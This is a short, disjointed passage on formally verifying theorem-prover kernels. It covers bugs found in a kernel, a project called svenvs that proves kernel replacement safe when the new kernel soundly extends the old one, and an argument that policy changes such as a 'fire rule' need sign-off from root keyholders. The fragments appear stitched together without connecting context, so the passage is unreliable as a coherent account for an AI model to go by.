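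The work uncovered two minor bugs in the kernel, although its author had designed it to be obviously correct and many careful people had read it. Neither bug seemed to allow a false proof. Running through the whole chain of upgrades took five days.

A more recent project, svenvs, applies the idea to replacing the kernel of a running theorem prover. It includes a machine-checked proof that the swap is safe exactly when the new kernel is a sound extension of the old one.

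A fidelity claim can justify a faster checker, but not a different policy. For example, no proof can establish whether the engineers should change the fire rule from 10 seconds to 5. The root keyholders should have to sign such a change, and the engineers should then recheck the installed core against the new rule, because its existing proof covers only the old one.
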